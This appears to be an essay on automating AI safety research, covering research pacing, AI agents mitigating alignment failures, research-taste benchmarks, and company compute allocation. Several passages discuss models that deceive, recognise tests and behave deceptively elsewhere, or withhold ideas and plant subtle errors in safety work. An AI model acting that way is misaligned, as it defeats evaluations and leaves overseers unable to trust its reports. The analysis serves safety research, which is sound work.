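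Amodei's argument about pacing depends on how much safety research a company finishes before each more capable model arrives. Suppose a company builds a new model every 12 months and completes 12 safety projects in that time. AI then doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 50 percent faster. The next model arrives after six months, when the safety team has completed nine projects, so the team is less well prepared for each model even though it is working faster.

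### AI agents as safety researchers

AI can also do safety research directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models with public weights. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

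This counts as safety research if the methods also work on other models. To get it, Anthropic only had to decide to run the agents on these problems, and did not have to wait for its staff to have spare time.

Even without special insight, the agents have an advantage because they can try a great many methods and use the scores to pick the best. Suppose that methods vary in quality along a bell curve. If 28 people propose one method each, the best will typically be about 2 standard deviations above the average. If agents whose ideas are no better on average try 1,000 methods, their best will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above it. A company with a reliable score can therefore use more computing power to find better methods.

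These failures were already well characterised, as the paper's title indicates. Before the agents began, people had worked out what counted as deception or sycophancy and how to measure it. The models were also small, and a method that stops a small model from deceiving people may fail on a frontier model that can deceive them more cleverly.

### Choosing which research to do

Without a score, somebody has to judge which ideas deserve the staff and chips. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this skill in models by asking them to choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

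Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55, and random guessing would get 46 right on average. Guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4 percent of the time. Since this was the highest score among several models, some of it may well be luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored close to chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. AI improved quickly at many other tasks between August and November, but there is no sign of progress on this test.

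The estimate of 77 percent for people implies that the experts' choices are an imperfect standard. A model might sometimes disagree with the experts because they missed something. But a company would have to carry out both projects to tell those cases from ordinary mistakes, and good judgement is supposed to make that unnecessary.

On capability research, models seem to have better judgement than people. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments throughout. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, models first matched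 the experts' best attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5 reached its score.

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* differ in more than subject, so their results don't establish that AI has good taste in capability research and poor taste in safety research. In *TasteVal*, the model was given the result of each experiment before it chose the next, so it could recover from a bad guess. In *TASTE*, it had to judge written proposals without any results. Models might do equally badly at choosing between written proposals for capability research, and much better at safety research if they could run experiments. Testing both skills on both kinds of research would show how much of the gap comes from the subject.

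Until then, the results are a reason to keep people in charge of choosing safety projects and to expect that AI will save the least time on that choice. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers similarly reported delegating work they could easily check and keeping most high-level design for themselves.

### Does automation favour capability research?

Many researchers would expect AI to speed up capability research more than safety research, because success in capability research is easier to measure. Developers need a way to recognise success on a task before they can train a model by rewarding it, and a way to rank results before the model can try a thousand variations and keep the best. A benchmark result or the speed of a program can be used for both. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model much smarter than people would remain honest.

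Clear scores also affect how managers assign agents. If 100 agents working on capabilities raise a benchmark by five points, while 100 working on safety produce arguments that nobody has time to evaluate, a manager under delivery pressure will probably assign the next 100 to capabilities. Measurable tasks crowd out others among human staff too, and automation could make this worse by increasing what each hour on a measurable task produces.

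The reply is that researchers can also give much safety work a clear score. The ten failures in the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues are examples. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and count how often a method finds it, as OpenAI proposed for Superalignment in 2023. The team's weak-to-strong experiments measured how much of a stronger model's ability a weaker supervisor could bring out. Some capability research is also hard to score, such as deciding which basic approach will still work in two years.

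If a company can measure a known failure, it can no longer easily blame a shortage of researchers for not working on it, because AI agents can look for a fix. But a score can mislead. Suppose agents look for the training method that most reduces deception in a test. One method makes the model more honest, while another teaches it to recognise the test and deceive people only elsewhere. Both get a perfect score. Researchers can catch some of these cases by keeping a second set of tests that the agents never see, though a model that is good at spotting tests may pass those too.

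Scores are least useful for dangers that nobody has described yet. Agents working towards a list of scores would miss these dangers, which Anthropic's exit criteria in the spring of 2026 also did not cover. Turning a vague worry into something measurable is therefore one of the most valuable things people could do with the time AI frees. It takes the kind of judgement that models did badly on in *TASTE*, but once it is done, AI agents can take over much of the remaining work.

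### What Carlsmith's argument asks of a company

Joe Carlsmith has made a detailed case for automating alignment research. His *AI for AI Safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps people build still more capable AI. In the other, it helps them make AI safer, which lets them safely use more capable systems and get more help from those. Carlsmith argues that either the second loop must keep up with the first or people must hold the first back, and that safety researchers working without AI are unlikely to keep up.

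Carlsmith's goal in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) is a system that can do alignment research about as well as top human experts and that people can trust to do it, much like the automated researcher OpenAI planned for Superalignment. Many copies of such a system could work around the clock. They could also help align a more capable successor, which would continue the work.

One objection is that this uses AI that may be misaligned to solve misalignment. A model with hidden aims could withhold its best ideas or put subtle errors into its results. Carlsmith takes this seriously and thinks much depends on how well people can evaluate the research. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical work than conceptual work, because experiments give people something to check, while conceptual work has to be judged mainly by argument. The results from *TASTE* and from Chen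 Yueh-Han and colleagues fit that division fairly well, although *TASTE* tested how models judge research rather than how they do it.

Even if the method works, a company must give automated safety researchers enough compute to use it, and may have to slow its capability research while they catch up. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, which is a small step of this kind. Benton's argument that competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety applies just as much when the researchers are AI systems, because they run on chips that other teams want.

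Automation makes it much easier to move capacity to safety. When Anthropic moved capability researchers to other work, it had to persuade them to switch and wait while they learned a new field. An AI agent can switch from capabilities to safety as soon as someone changes its instructions. In slack research terms, AI labour is closer to spare cash than to spare employees. A company that runs thousands of research agents can no longer say that its researchers have the wrong training for safety work, so the share of capacity it gives to safety will reflect its priorities more directly.

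A company can move AI agents off safety research as easily as it can assign them to it. Human researchers can complain or resign, as Leike and others did at OpenAI, but if a manager cuts the number of agents working on safety from 1,000 to 300, nobody outside the company may find out. A company that promises to automate safety research would therefore need to reserve a share of its compute for that work and have someone who can check that it does.

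METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety as part of its assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The report gives no reason, and there may have been a harmless one, such as a shortage of time. METR staff now have employee-like access to the company, so Anthropic could let them finish the check, starting with what its research agents work on.
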